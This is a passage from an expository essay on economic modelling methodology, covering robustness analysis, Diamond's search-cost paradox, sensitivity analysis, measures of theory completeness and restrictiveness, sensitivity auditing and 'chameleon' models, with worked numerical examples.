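Both calculations assume that employers maximise profit. Lester found that employment grew in some southern industries after a minimum wage came in. His figures could therefore be evidence against competition among employers rather than against profit maximisation.

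Few towns have literally one employer, so it is worth asking what happens in between. If *n* employers of equal size each decide how many people to hire, taking the others' hiring as given, the condition becomes 20 − *L* = 4 + *L* + *L*/*n*. The table shows employment in thousands:

| Employers | No minimum wage | Minimum of $13 | Minimum of $14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.33 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.40 | 7 | 6 |
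| 4 | 7.11 | 7 | 6 |
| Very many | 8.00 | 7 | 6 |

Adding a second employer reverses the result for a $14 minimum wage, but a $13 minimum still creates jobs in a town with two employers. An economist who advises the town therefore needs to know how much power its employers have over wages, not just whether they have any.

Rodrik suggests four things to check when choosing between models, starting with the critical assumption. An economist can count the employers, find out what share of the jobs each provides, and ask how easily a new firm could open. Knowing what happens when an employer cuts pay would be even more useful. With many employers, a firm that offers $11 when the others pay $12 loses all its workers, while a single employer that cuts its wage from $9.33 to $8.33 loses fewer than a fifth.

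The second check is whether the mechanism operates. The single employer pays $9.33 to workers whose marginal product is $14.67, so it would hire more people at the current wage if they applied. Managers who complain of vacancies they can't fill, but won't raise pay, are behaving as this model predicts. Managers can also answer questions about vacancies more easily than questions about marginal cost.

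The third check is to test the models' predictions about employment, which requires comparing the town with a similar one that has no new minimum wage. The fourth is to test the models' other predictions. In this example, output falls by about a fifth with many employers and rises by about a tenth with one. If the town consumes most of what it produces, prices should rise if there are many employers and fall if there is only one.

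Friedman would have doubted the first check. Ivarola answers that even if no assumption is fully realistic, economists can still ask whether one is more realistic than another. For nurses in a town with one hospital, assuming a single employer is clearly more realistic than assuming very many, and economists can tell this without waiting for employment figures.

Rodrik describes his procedure only roughly, and *Modeling model selection in model pluralism* (Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni, 2018) works out a formal version. The procedure is easiest to use when economists already have two models that differ in one respect. *Deidealization* argues that in larger models, replacing a false assumption with a truer one rarely just reverses the original simplification, because models are less flexible than philosophers have supposed. For example, macroeconomists who replaced the single household with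 unequal ones also had to specify who owned houses, who held cash and what the government did with its savings.

### Do nearly true assumptions give nearly true conclusions?

The minimum-wage model with "very many" employers assumes that no single employer affects the wage. No real town meets this condition. But with a hundred employers, employment before the minimum wage is 7.96 thousand instead of 8 thousand, so the assumption is almost true and the conclusion almost right.

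Simon (1963) turned this kind of reasoning into a rule to replace what he called Friedman's "principle of unreality". His "principle of continuity of approximation" holds that if real conditions are close enough to a theory's assumptions, the conclusions will be approximately correct. He thought Galileo had studied falling bodies in a vacuum because real conditions sometimes come close to one, not because assuming something false had any merit. He called false premises "a necessary evil" that scientists accept because they can only calculate so much. He added that the usual statistical tests show only whether a difference between theory and observation is likely to be due to chance, not whether the approximation is close enough.

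Simon's principle explains why the shot put and the tennis ball differ, and it lets economists use false assumptions without treating their falsehood as a virtue. Simon presents the principle as general, but whether it holds in a given model is a mathematical question. In some models, the conclusion changes abruptly if the assumption is even slightly false.

### A search cost of one cent

The best-known example comes from Diamond's *A Model of Price Adjustment* (1971). In a simplified version, many shops sell the same item, which costs them $2. Each buyer wants one and will pay up to $10. A buyer learns a shop's price only by going there. The first visit is free, and each further visit costs one cent.

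If buyers could see every price at no cost, the shops would undercut one another until the price reached $2. With a search cost of just one cent, the price rises to $10. Suppose every shop charges $2, and one raises its price to just under $2.01. A customer who is already inside could save almost a cent by leaving, but leaving costs a cent, so the customer stays and buys. Every other shop has the same reason to raise its price, and once they all have, each can add nearly another cent. This continues until the price reaches $10, the most buyers will pay.

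No shop gains by cutting its price from $10 either. Buyers do not know about the cut until they walk in, so a shop that charges $9 attracts no extra customers and gets a dollar less from each one it has. The shops also cannot settle at a mixture of prices. The cheapest shop could always charge a little more, since its customers cannot find a better price elsewhere, so the lowest price in the market must be $10.

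Neither the number of shops nor the size of the search cost affects the final price, as long as the search cost is above zero. If a further visit cost a hundredth of a cent, the price would still rise to $10, only in smaller steps. The price is $2 only when the search cost is exactly zero, so no positive cost is close enough to zero for Simon's principle to work.

The conclusion also depends on the first visit being free. If that visit cost a cent too, buyers would expect to pay $10 for something worth $10 to them and end up a cent worse off, so nobody would go shopping. Stiglitz (1979), in *Equilibrium in Product Markets with Imperfect Information*, calls this result a "disturbing paradox" because a tiny cost can destroy a market.

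He also shows how far the result can change advice about competition. Suppose a thousand people shop each day and it costs $800 a day to run a shop. At $10 an item, the shops together earn $8,000 a day above the cost of the goods, so new shops keep opening until there are ten and each breaks even. A single shop would charge the same price and save the $7,200 a day that the other nine cost to run. Stiglitz does not recommend monopoly on this basis, and says in a footnote that competition has other, probably more important advantages. But an economist using the standard model, in which buyers know every price, would not have seen that opening more shops could be pure waste.

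Thirty years after Diamond's paper, Stiglitz made this the central lesson of his Nobel lecture, *Information and the Change in the Paradigm in Economics* (2001). Economists had always known that real people lack perfect information, he says, but they hoped that an economy with nearly perfect information would look very much like one with perfect information. They supported this hope with Alfred Marshall's motto, *Natura non facit saltum* ("nature does not make leaps"). Stiglitz and his colleagues found that "even a small amount of information imperfection" could have a profound effect, and he concluded that the standard model was not robust.

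Stiglitz contrasts this with George Stigler's view that the standard results would still hold once economists counted information among the costs of doing business. In the example, buyers never make a second visit when the price is $10, so they spend nothing on search. An economist who measured the importance of information by what people spend on it would conclude that it did not matter, even though the cost of getting it has raised the price by $8.

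### What drives Diamond's result?

Diamond's conclusion can be tested in the same way as the one it overturned. He wrote that he had chosen his model "more for mathematical tractability than for realism". He singled out the assumption that each shop receives a constant share of the buyers, whatever it has charged in the past, as "both unrealistic and important". If a shop could win more visitors through a reputation for low prices, it would have a reason to charge less than $10. In that case, Diamond expected the price to end up between the competitive and monopoly levels.

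It also matters that sellers name a price and buyers can only take it or leave it, a rule *Search* states when it presents the argument. If buyers could haggle, one who was ready to walk out might get part of the $8 gain.

The most important premise is that every buyer has to pay to find a second price. Stiglitz's 1979 article describes markets in which some people are better informed, for instance because they buy a newspaper that lists all the prices. To see what these informed buyers change, suppose there are two shops and 100 buyers. Twenty see both prices for free and go to the cheaper shop. The other eighty pick a shop at random, forty to each, and can visit the other shop for a cent.

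The shops can no longer settle at $10 or any other single price above cost, because either could charge slightly less and win all twenty informed buyers. Instead, each varies its price unpredictably within a range, much as real shops hold sales. At the top of the range a shop sells only to its forty uninformed visitors, and at the bottom it sells to sixty people. Both prices must be equally profitable, or the shop would stop charging one of them, so the smallest margin over cost is two thirds of the largest. The average margin is 81 per cent of the largest.

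An uninformed buyer who meets the highest price can therefore expect to save 19 per cent of the largest margin by trying the other shop. To keep this customer, the shop must make sure that the saving is no more than a cent. The largest margin is then about five cents, and the highest price is $2.05. The same calculation for other numbers of informed buyers gives:

| Buyers who see both prices | Range of prices |
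|---|---|
| None | $10.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9.98 to $10.00 |
| 1 in 100 | $2.98 to $3.00 |
| 1 in 5 | $2.04 to $2.05 |

So the assumption that nobody can compare prices for free is critical in Rodrik's sense. If just one buyer in a hundred can, the price falls from $10 to about $3. That is closer to the standard model's prediction, but a search cost of one cent still keeps the price about 50% above the competitive level.

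Simon's principle holds again when some buyers in the market are informed. If one buyer in a hundred is informed and the search cost falls from a cent to a tenth of a cent, the margin falls from about a dollar to about ten cents, and it vanishes as the search cost approaches zero. But the effect on the price is still a hundred times the search cost. Knowing that a small enough error does little harm is not much help until one has measured how small it has to be.

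### Agreement among false models

When economists can't make an assumption true, they can replace it with a different false one and see whether the conclusion changes. Philosophers call this robustness analysis, and the biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument for it in 1966. Ecologists, like economists, cannot build a model that is general, precise and realistic at once, so he proposed that they study the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways. If the models agree, the result probably does not come from the simplifications of any one of them. "Our truth", he wrote, "is the intersection of independent lies." Veit goes further and argues that scientists need several models for almost any aspect of almost any phenomenon.

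The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni applied the idea to economics in 2010. They argued that economic theorists are often doing robustness analysis when they publish one article after another proving similar results from slightly different assumptions, even though this can look like idle tinkering. One of their cases was a theory of why industry gathers in one region. Paul Krugman's original 1991 model used the Dixit–Stiglitz demand function. To avoid modelling a transport industry, he also assumed that part of every shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg, which nobody believed was true. When other economists got broadly similar results with different demand functions and ordinary transport costs, they had some reason to think the melting assumption was harmless.

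An example with invented numbers shows why agreement between models might count as evidence. Suppose a conclusion is as likely to be true as false. A model is certain to yield it if it is true, but also yields it half the time if it is false, because one of the model's assumptions is misleading. When one model yields the conclusion, the probability that it is true rises from 50 to 67 per cent. When three models do, and their false assumptions mislead independently of one another, it rises to 89 per cent. But if all three share the same misleading assumption, the second and third models add no evidence, and the probability stays at 67 per cent.

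The last case is the main objection to robustness analysis, which the philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova pressed in 2011. Economic models usually come from the same tradition and have much in common, so they may agree because they share a false assumption. In the minimum-wage example, an economist could replace the straight lines with curves, make workers more or less eager to work, and vary how fast the marginal product falls. As long as employers took the wage as given, a minimum above the market wage would never create jobs. The conclusion would seem extremely robust but could still be wrong in a town with one employer.

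Diamond's result would pass a similar check. The price stays at $10 whether there are five shops or five thousand, and whether search costs are large, small or different for each buyer. The result fails only if some buyers can compare prices for free, so the check would miss the problem unless someone thought to include such buyers.

Kuorikoski and his co-authors reply that robustness analysis was never meant to remove every shared assumption. Ivarola explains the distinction behind this reply, which Kuorikoski and Lehtinen drew in 2009. A model's substantive assumptions describe the causes that the economist believes are at work, while its auxiliary assumptions make the mathematics manageable. Robustness analysis varies the auxiliary assumptions and keeps the substantive ones. If the conclusion survives, the economist knows that it follows from the proposed causes and not from auxiliary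 assumptions such as melting goods or straight lines. Showing that those causes operate in the real world takes separate evidence.

This is a good reply, but it means that robustness analysis can show less than Levins's slogan suggests. If models share a false substantive assumption, their agreement is not evidence about the world, so economists still have to study employers or buyers directly. The reply also depends on sorting the assumptions correctly. "Employers take the wage as given" can look like a mathematical convenience until someone works out the case of a single employer. And economists may not choose their auxiliary assumptions independently. If Korinek is right that assumptions that simplify the mathematics also tend to make markets stable and efficient, several models can be misleading in the same direction even though no two share an equation.

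Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, count an outcome as a theory's prediction only if it follows from every plausible way of modelling the situation. If it follows from only some of them, they suggest, economists can still use the theory to criticise anyone who argues as though only one model were possible.

Under either model, a minimum wage of $16 would leave the town with 4,000 jobs, fewer than before. If the figures for marginal product are right, an economist can predict job losses without knowing how many employers there are. At $14 the models disagree, so the economist can only point out that "minimum wages destroy jobs" assumes that employers compete for workers, and that "minimum wages create jobs" assumes that they have a good deal of power over pay.

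## How can the error from a simplification be measured?

Robustness analysis can show that a forecast depends on how many employers a town has, but not how large the error is if an economist gets that number wrong, or whether a more detailed model would do better. A more detailed model might do worse, because every detail requires estimating more numbers, and each estimate has some error.

### Too simple or too complex

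Saltelli credits the ecologist Robert O'Neill with the conjecture that a model's total error is smallest at an intermediate level of complexity. A model that is too simple misses important features of the system, which causes systematic errors. Making it more complex adds parameters that must be estimated, and the errors in those estimates carry through to the model's output.

In an invented example, five things influence the price of wheat. Leaving one out of a forecast causes a typical error of 6, 4, 3, 2 or 1 cents a bushel, depending on which. The squares of unrelated errors add up, so leaving out all five gives a squared error of 36 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 66. Including an influence removes its error but adds 3 to the squared error, because the forecaster has to estimate how strong the influence is.

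| Influences included | Error from omissions | Error from estimates | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| Largest one | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| Largest two | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Largest three | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Largest four | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| All five | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The best forecast leaves out the smallest influence, even though it is real. This supports Friedman, since adding something true to the model makes its predictions worse. But whether to leave it out depends on how much data the forecaster has. With four times as much data, each estimate might add only 0.75 to the error, and the best forecast would then include all five influences.

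Statisticians typically find the minimum by holding back part of their data, fitting several versions of a model to the rest, and keeping the version that best predicts the part they held back. Saltelli says the minimum is harder to find in mathematical modelling. A policy model often describes something that has not happened yet, such as the economy of 2100, so there are no outcomes to hold back. A good fit to the past is weak evidence, because modellers can adjust a model with many parameters "to produce virtually any desired behaviour", in a phrase Saltelli quotes. A real forecaster also cannot fill in the table's column for omissions without knowing what is missing.

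### Changing one input at a time

The error from estimates is easier to study, because a modeller can change the inputs and see how the output changes. Many modellers change one input at a time, which can understate the error. For example, a finance ministry might expect a million people to claim $1,000 each from a new benefit, for a total of $1 billion. Either number could turn out to be up to 50% higher or lower than expected. If the ministry changes only one number, the cost ranges from $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion. But if both numbers are 50% higher than expected, the benefit will cost $2.25 billion.

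Variance-based sensitivity analysis avoids this mistake by varying all the inputs together. It starts from the variance of the output *Y*, which is the average squared distance of *Y* from its mean, and asks how much of it comes from each input *X*ᵢ. The first-order index is

*S*ᵢ = *V*(*E*[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / *V*(*Y*),

where *E*[*Y* | *X*ᵢ] is the average output for a given value of *X*ᵢ while everything else varies. *S*ᵢ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the modeller learned the true value of *X*ᵢ. The total index is

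*T*ᵢ = *E*[*V*(*Y* | all inputs except *X*ᵢ)] / *V*(*Y*),

which is the share that would remain, on average, if the modeller learned the true value of every input except *X*ᵢ.

A wheat trader's profit shows why both are needed. Let *X*₁ be the size of the trader's bet, positive for a bet that the price will rise and negative for a bet that it will fall. Let *X*₂ be the change in the price, so that profit is

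*Y* = *X*₁ × *X*₂.

The two inputs are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A modeller might start with both inputs at zero and change one at a time. Changing only the bet leaves profit at zero, because the price has not moved. Changing only the price also leaves profit at zero, because there is no bet. The modeller would conclude that neither input matters.

The first-order indices are also zero. For any given bet the average profit is *X*₁ × 0 = 0, so knowing only the bet does not improve the forecast, and neither does knowing only the price change. If the price change is known but the bet is not, the variance of profit is *X*₂², which averages 1. The total variance of profit is also 1, so *T*₁ = 1, and by the same reasoning *T*₂ = 1. All of the uncertainty comes from the interaction between the two inputs.

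This example is extreme because both inputs average zero. If they averaged 10 and still had a variance of 1, each would have a first-order index of just under 50 per cent, and their interaction would account for 0.5 per cent of the variance. A one-at-a-time check would then miss little. But in a model with dozens of equations, a modeller can rarely tell in advance how strong the interactions are.

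The total index gives a numerical test of Musgrave's negligibility assumption. If *T*ᵢ is close to zero, the modeller can fix input *i* at any value in its range with little effect on the result. A first-order index of zero is not enough to justify this, as the example of the trader's profit shows. A high first-order index identifies an input worth measuring more accurately.

One-at-a-time checks explore a smaller share of the possible input combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) explain this with geometry in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*. The possible values of three inputs form a cube. A modeller who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time moves towards the middle of a face, never a corner, so every point tested lies within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. This ball fills about half of the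 cube, but its equivalent for ten inputs fills only 0.25 per cent of the space. These percentages describe how much of the space the check can explore and don't measure the error in its result. A one-at-a-time check is good enough for a linear model, but only about 7 per cent of the papers they reviewed clearly used one.

They reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. About 41 per cent varied the inputs together, 34 per cent varied them one at a time, and the rest had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. Only 18 of the papers were in economics and finance, of which eight varied the inputs one at a time and five varied them together. Economists also often use "sensitivity analysis" to mean studying how uncertain a result is, rather than which inputs make it uncertain. An earlier keyword survey found that only a modest fraction of papers varied the inputs together, but it probably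 undercounted, since some authors use simple versions of these methods without naming them.

Saltelli and colleagues think modellers change one input at a time partly because the results are easy to interpret and the program is less likely to crash. Modellers may also dislike what a full analysis reveals. If it shows that a project could bring anything from a large loss to a large gain, the person who commissioned the study may not want to hear it, and the analyst may be tempted to narrow the ranges of the inputs. Sensitivity auditing includes a check for such narrowing.

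Even an honest analysis can start from the wrong ranges. Saltelli cites a 286-module computer model of a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in the United States. The modellers assumed that water moves through the rock at 0.01 to 1 millimetre a year. In 1996 researchers reported that the mountain contained traces of chlorine from nuclear tests, which implied a speed of about 3,000 millimetres a year. The modellers could have tested every speed in their original range without discovering the error.

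### How well could any theory do?

Sensitivity indices measure how uncertain a model's output is, not how far it is from the truth. Economists have to compare predictions with data to see how far off a model is, and then decide how large an error is acceptable. Friedman thought this depended partly on how well rival theories predict. But a theory can predict better than all its known rivals and still miss much that a better one would capture.

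Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose a measure that does not require knowing the better theory. They define

completeness = (naive error − model's error) ÷ (naive error − lowest achievable error).

The naive error is the error of a crude rule that any sensible theory should beat. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement on that error that the theory achieves.

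Fudenberg and colleagues apply their measure to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who were asked to value 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes each. For each lottery, the students stated the sure payment they considered as good as the lottery, called its certainty equivalent. For example, someone might value an even chance of $100 or nothing at $40. The naive rule predicts the average payout, $50 in this example. Expected utility theory allows for people disliking risk, and prospect theory also allows for them misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. To estimate the lowest achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table that predicts, for each lottery, the average answer to that lottery in the rest of the data.

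| Rule | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

For prospect theory the calculation is (103.81 − 67.38) ÷ (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 ÷ 38.23, or 95 per cent. The remaining error of 67.38 arises mostly because people disagree about the same lottery, and no rule that uses only the prizes and their probabilities could do much better. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, concludes that when a model is this close to the limit, better predictions require new variables, such as facts about the person or how the experimenter presented the lottery.

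Economic models are much less complete for some other problems, such as lotteries with unknown probabilities and people's first moves in an unfamiliar game, according to Liang. The score also depends on which cases the researchers choose. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a model of how people play a game for the first time was 68 per cent complete for one set of games, but 97 per cent complete for games in which one move was clearly the best reply to an opponent who chooses at random.

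### Theories that fit almost anything

A theory can also get a high score because it is flexible enough to fit almost any answers. To check for this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, fit theories to made-up data. They generated 100 sets of answers at random, subject only to a few sensible rules, such as that a better lottery is worth at least as much as a worse one. They then calculated

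restrictiveness = average of (theory's smallest possible error ÷ naive rule's error).

If the theory can fit every set of answers perfectly, its restrictiveness is 0. If it never does better than the naive rule, its restrictiveness is 1. An ideal theory fits the real data well and the made-up data badly. For the 25 Zurich lotteries that involved only gains, the results were:

| Theory | Adjustable parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
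|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, full version | 3 | 95% | 0.29 |
| Misjudged probabilities only | 2 | 91% | 0.49 |
| Risk aversion and a simpler form of misjudgement | 2 | 84% | 0.43 |
| Expected utility theory | 1 | 18% | 0.81 |

The full version of prospect theory was on average 71 per cent complete for hypothetical answers, so its 95 per cent for real people's answers is much less impressive. Dropping risk aversion lowers completeness by only four points and makes the theory considerably more restrictive, so the version with misjudged probabilities alone looks better.

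Friedman had confidence in hypotheses that survive many chances to fail. Restrictiveness indicates how many chances a theory had, and prospect theory had fewer than its success suggests. In *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022) suspect that much of behavioural economics has the same problem because it has tried to accommodate more kinds of behaviour, which "inevitably blunts its ability to predict".

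Restrictiveness depends on how researchers generate the made-up answers. When Fudenberg and colleagues made small changes to their procedure, the score for prospect theory averaged 0.30 but ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. Restrictiveness is still a better guide to flexibility than the usual method of counting parameters, because theories with the same number of parameters can differ in flexibility. Two theories in the table have two parameters each but different scores, and the difference can be much larger than it is there. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, simulated answers from people who followed a two-parameter version of expected utility theory, then compared that theory with a two-parameter rival. Two standard criteria that penalise a theory for each parameter identified the true theory only 48 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. The two parameters of expected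 utility theory affect its predictions in nearly the same way, while the rival's two parameters have different effects, so the rival could often fit the random noise in the answers better than the true theory did.

Completeness and restrictiveness cannot rank two theories when one fits better and the other rules out more. Cueva combines fit and flexibility in a single number, the length of the shortest message that would describe the data using the theory. The message is shorter when the theory fits the data well and longer when the theory could also fit many other data sets. This criterion identified the true theory in 99 per cent of the simulations, though the task is easier there than in real life because one of the two candidates is exactly right. On the Zurich data, the criterion favoured simple theories of misjudged probabilities over richer versions of prospect theory, much as the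 earlier comparison had.

Both approaches measure fit after adjusting a theory's parameters to the data. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) tests theories without this adjustment, using parameter values that earlier researchers considered plausible. Prospect theory kept 66 per cent of its fitted completeness and expected utility theory kept 85 per cent. Disappointment aversion, in which people dislike getting less than they expected, kept only 3 per cent, so nearly all of its apparent success had come from fitting. Although prospect theory kept a smaller share of its own score than expected utility theory did, it still predicted best.

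Einsiedler also requires economists to state in advance which situations a theory covers. If they include a situation where the theory predicts worse than the naive rule, the theory's overall completeness falls. Musgrave worried that economists could narrow a theory's domain after a failed prediction, and this scoring rule discourages them from starting with a domain that is too wide.

### New lotteries and new people

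Policy usually depends on predictions for situations outside the original data. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested such predictions using answers about lotteries from 44 groups of people. They compared economic theories with flexible machine-learning methods that contain no economic theory, including a random forest. When they fitted and tested the methods on the same group, the random forest beat both prospect theory and expected utility theory in 38 of the 44 groups. Prospect theory's errors were only 6 per cent larger on average than the random forest's.

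They then fitted each method to one group, used it to predict another, and divided its error by the smallest error any of the methods could achieve when fitted directly to the second group. In the middle 90 per cent of cases, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest sometimes predicted a new group as well as prospect theory did, but its worst predictions were much less accurate.

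An example adapted from the paper shows why. People value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A machine-learning method trained only on this lottery may predict $3 for every lottery. An economist can fit expected utility theory by letting the satisfaction from *z* dollars be *z*^0.576, because half of 10^0.576 equals 3^0.576. For a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10 per cent and $10 otherwise, the machine-learning method still predicts $3, which is absurd because the lottery never pays less than $10. The theory predicts $10.87, close to the $11 at which people in the example value it.

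The advantage almost disappeared among 30 groups from different countries who had answered questions about nearly the same 27 lotteries. The theories therefore helped much more with unfamiliar lotteries than with unfamiliar people. These results support Hausman's argument about used cars, since the method that predicted best on familiar lotteries was less reliable on unfamiliar ones. But they do not show that realistic assumptions were the reason. People do not calculate 10^0.576 before choosing a lottery, and the theory extrapolated well because it relates lotteries to one another in a sensible way. Liang reports a similar result for welfare payments, where recommendations for new places were better when based on economic models than on machine learning, but says more evidence is needed to establish how general the pattern is.

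Most of the results in Andrews and colleagues assume that the new situation comes from the same population of situations as the old ones. That is doubtful for a reform that no government has tried. An economist could get around this with a record of what the model predicted before each earlier reform and what happened afterwards, but few policies have such a record. *General Social Agents* (2025) sets out a related method for experiments. Researchers define a population of situations in advance and compare two models on a sample of them to estimate which would predict better across the rest.

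Two papers use a different test, predicting new decisions by people whose other choices are already known. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) tests whether a person's choices in some economic domains improve forecasts of that person's choices in another. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) assigns each person a type based on their behaviour in several games, then uses it to predict what they do in a game left out of the analysis. The competing machine-learning method uses data on how other people played that game, so a theory that matched its accuracy would have done so with less information.

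### What is missing from both the model and the data

None of these methods can detect a factor that nobody has put into the model or recorded in the data, so a theory can be 100 per cent complete and still omit a factor that matters. For example, suppose half of the people in an experiment value an even chance of $100 at $30, and the other half value it at $50 because they are younger, but the researchers did not record anyone's age. The naive prediction of $50 has an average squared error of 200. A theory that predicts $40 for everyone has an error of 100, and so does the lookup table, so the theory is 100 per cent complete. If the researchers had recorded ages, the lookup table would have made no errors, and the same theory would be only 50 per cent complete.

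Testing the theory on new groups might not reveal the problem. If every group had the same mixture of ages, the theory would do equally well in all of them.

The wheat model has the same weakness. A sensitivity analysis cannot assign an index to the fertiliser in the river, because the river is not one of the model's inputs. Even if the model predicted the price and sales of wheat as accurately as possible, it would contain no information about the fish. To learn about them, an economist would have to ask the people who live downstream or test the water.

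## When is an omission transparent?

People who live downstream can object to a forecast that leaves out the river only if they know about the omission. A modeller has to tell readers what is missing, why, which results depend on it, and which uses of the model it rules out, so that they can judge the omission. For the wheat model, a short note would do: "We left out fertiliser in the river because we wanted to forecast the price of wheat and had no data on the water. Including it would barely change our forecast. The model is not suitable for deciding how much wheat the country ought to grow."

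A list of assumptions covers only the first of these points. The last two take more work, because the modeller has to rerun the model and consider how other people might use it.

### Seven rules for an audit

Sensitivity auditing is a checklist for getting this information about models that influence policy. An early version appeared in *What do I make of your Latinorum* (2012). The title comes from Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, in which a priest uses Latin to put off a young man who wants to get married. The paper warns that modellers can use mathematics in the same way.

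Saltelli lists seven rules. To illustrate them, suppose a ministry announces that a $14 minimum wage will destroy 2,000 of the 8,000 jobs in the town from the earlier example.

| Rule | A question for the ministry |
|---|---|
| 1. Check for rhetorical use of mathematics | Could a supply-and-demand diagram have given the same answer? If so, what do the other equations add besides authority? |
| 2. Hunt for assumptions | How many employers does the town have, and did the ministry assume that none of them can influence wages? |
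| 3. Detect pseudo-science | Did anyone narrow or widen the range of estimates after seeing the results? |
| 4. Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Did the ministry try the model with one, two and four employers before publishing? |
| 5. Aim for transparency | Could a trade union reproduce the figure of 2,000 from what the ministry published? |
| 6. Do the right sums | Should the ministry be counting jobs, or what workers earn in total? |
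| 7. Explore all the assumptions together | Did the ministry vary the number of employers and the workers' productivity at the same time, or only one by one? |

The sixth rule can change the debate even if the ministry's arithmetic is correct. Total pay in the town falls from $96,000 an hour to $84,000 if there are many employers, but rises from about $50,000 to $84,000 if there is only one. Someone who cares mainly about workers' incomes would learn more from these figures than from the number of jobs.

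The checklist has no pass mark, so an auditor who dislikes a policy can always find one more questionable assumption. The 2012 paper tries to address this with an "extended peer community", in which people affected by the policy examine the model along with the experts. This would help in the example, since the town's workers know how many firms are hiring.

In 2014, Saltelli and Mario Giampietro published a critique of this kind about the Ecological Footprint, which measures how much of the Earth's surface people need to supply what they use and absorb their carbon dioxide. According to Saltelli, the official figure is about 1.6 planets, but nature would need 2.5 planets just to process the nitrogen that farmers use, and no number of planets could bring back an extinct species. The figure therefore depends on which kinds of damage one counts.

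Other critics found that it also depends on a single uncertain input, the rate at which forests absorb carbon. In a 2013 paper, Linus Blomqvist and colleagues showed that the whole excess over one planet came from carbon dioxide, which the method converts into the area of forest needed to absorb it. This forest made up about 0.8 of a total of 1.5 planets. If forests absorbed carbon twice as fast as the method assumes, the total would be about 1.1.

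The footprint's creators replied that it covers only demands on biologically productive land and sea, and is deliberately cautious. This is a fair description of its scope, but people who hear that humanity uses 1.6 planets don't hear the description. Saltelli adds that even well-informed scientists have defended the number to him because they liked its message. (He helped to invent sensitivity auditing, so his own audits are not independent evidence that it works.)

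In June 2020, when governments were relying on models of the Covid-19 pandemic, Saltelli and 21 co-authors published a shorter list in *Nature*. In this manifesto, they tell modellers to mind their assumptions, hubris, framing, consequences and unknowns. They warn against adding detail for its own sake (hubris), warn that a precise number can do harm, for instance by giving officials false confidence (consequences), and ask experts to admit when they have no answer (unknowns). Saltelli and Monica Di Fiore expanded the manifesto into a book, *The Politics of Modelling*, in 2023. The five headings are easier to remember than the seven rules but harder to enforce, because nobody can check whether a modeller has guarded against hubris.

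### Chameleons

Economists sometimes disclose an omission and then carry on as though it did not matter. *Camaleones* (Pfleiderer, 2014), the Spanish translation of an essay on the misuse of models in finance, calls models used this way "chameleons". Pfleiderer does not object to "bookshelf" models, which show only that certain conclusions follow from certain assumptions. A bookshelf model becomes a chameleon when someone uses it to recommend a policy but defends it as mere theory once a critic questions the assumptions.

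He explains how this happens without anyone being dishonest. An economist, Q, proves a result, X, under certain assumptions. Other people then write "Q shows that X" without mentioning the assumptions. If a sceptic raises them, X's supporters answer that every model has unrealistic assumptions, or that nobody has yet refuted X with data. X is then "innocent until proven guilty", a phrase from the passage that *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) reproduces.

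Pfleiderer's first example is DeAngelo and Stulz's (2013) *Liquid-claim production, risk management and bank capital structure*, which argues that banks do best with high leverage. A bank with high leverage funds itself almost entirely with borrowed money, including deposits. Suppose depositors accept 1 percentage point less interest than other investors because they can withdraw their money at any time. A bank with $100 of assets saves $1 a year if it funds them all with deposits, and 80 cents if its owners put up $20. If the assets are perfectly safe, as they are in DeAngelo and Stulz's main model, the owners should put up nothing.

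But suppose there is a one in ten chance each year that the assets lose up to $20, and that a bank failure does $10 of damage. The bank funded entirely by deposits fails whenever it loses anything, so the expected damage is $1 a year, which cancels out the saving. The bank with $20 from its owners survives every loss and keeps its saving of 80 cents.

DeAngelo and Stulz were open about all of this, writing in their introduction that the model leaves out taxes, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest, and that it "obviously" ignores some important influences on real banks. Pfleiderer compares their paper to an imaginary one that uses a model without liver disease or drunk driving to prove that people should drink alcohol all day. In September 2013, *The Economist* cited DeAngelo and Stulz in an article about whether banks should have to hold more capital. It told readers they had shown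 that high leverage was better for banks, but the passage Pfleiderer quotes does not mention that the model assumes safe assets. The paper does support a narrower claim, that banks would have a reason to borrow heavily even without tax breaks or government guarantees.

Pfleiderer proposes a "real-world filter" to catch chameleons. Before applying a model, economists should ask whether its assumptions fit what they already know and whether it leaves out anything crucial. He applies the filter to the theory that short-term debt disciplines bank managers. In a model by Douglas Diamond and Raghuram Rajan, a manager could threaten to stop working unless the bank pays him more, but doesn't dare because frightened depositors would withdraw their money. Some economists cited this kind of discipline as a reason not to make banks safer by requiring more capital.

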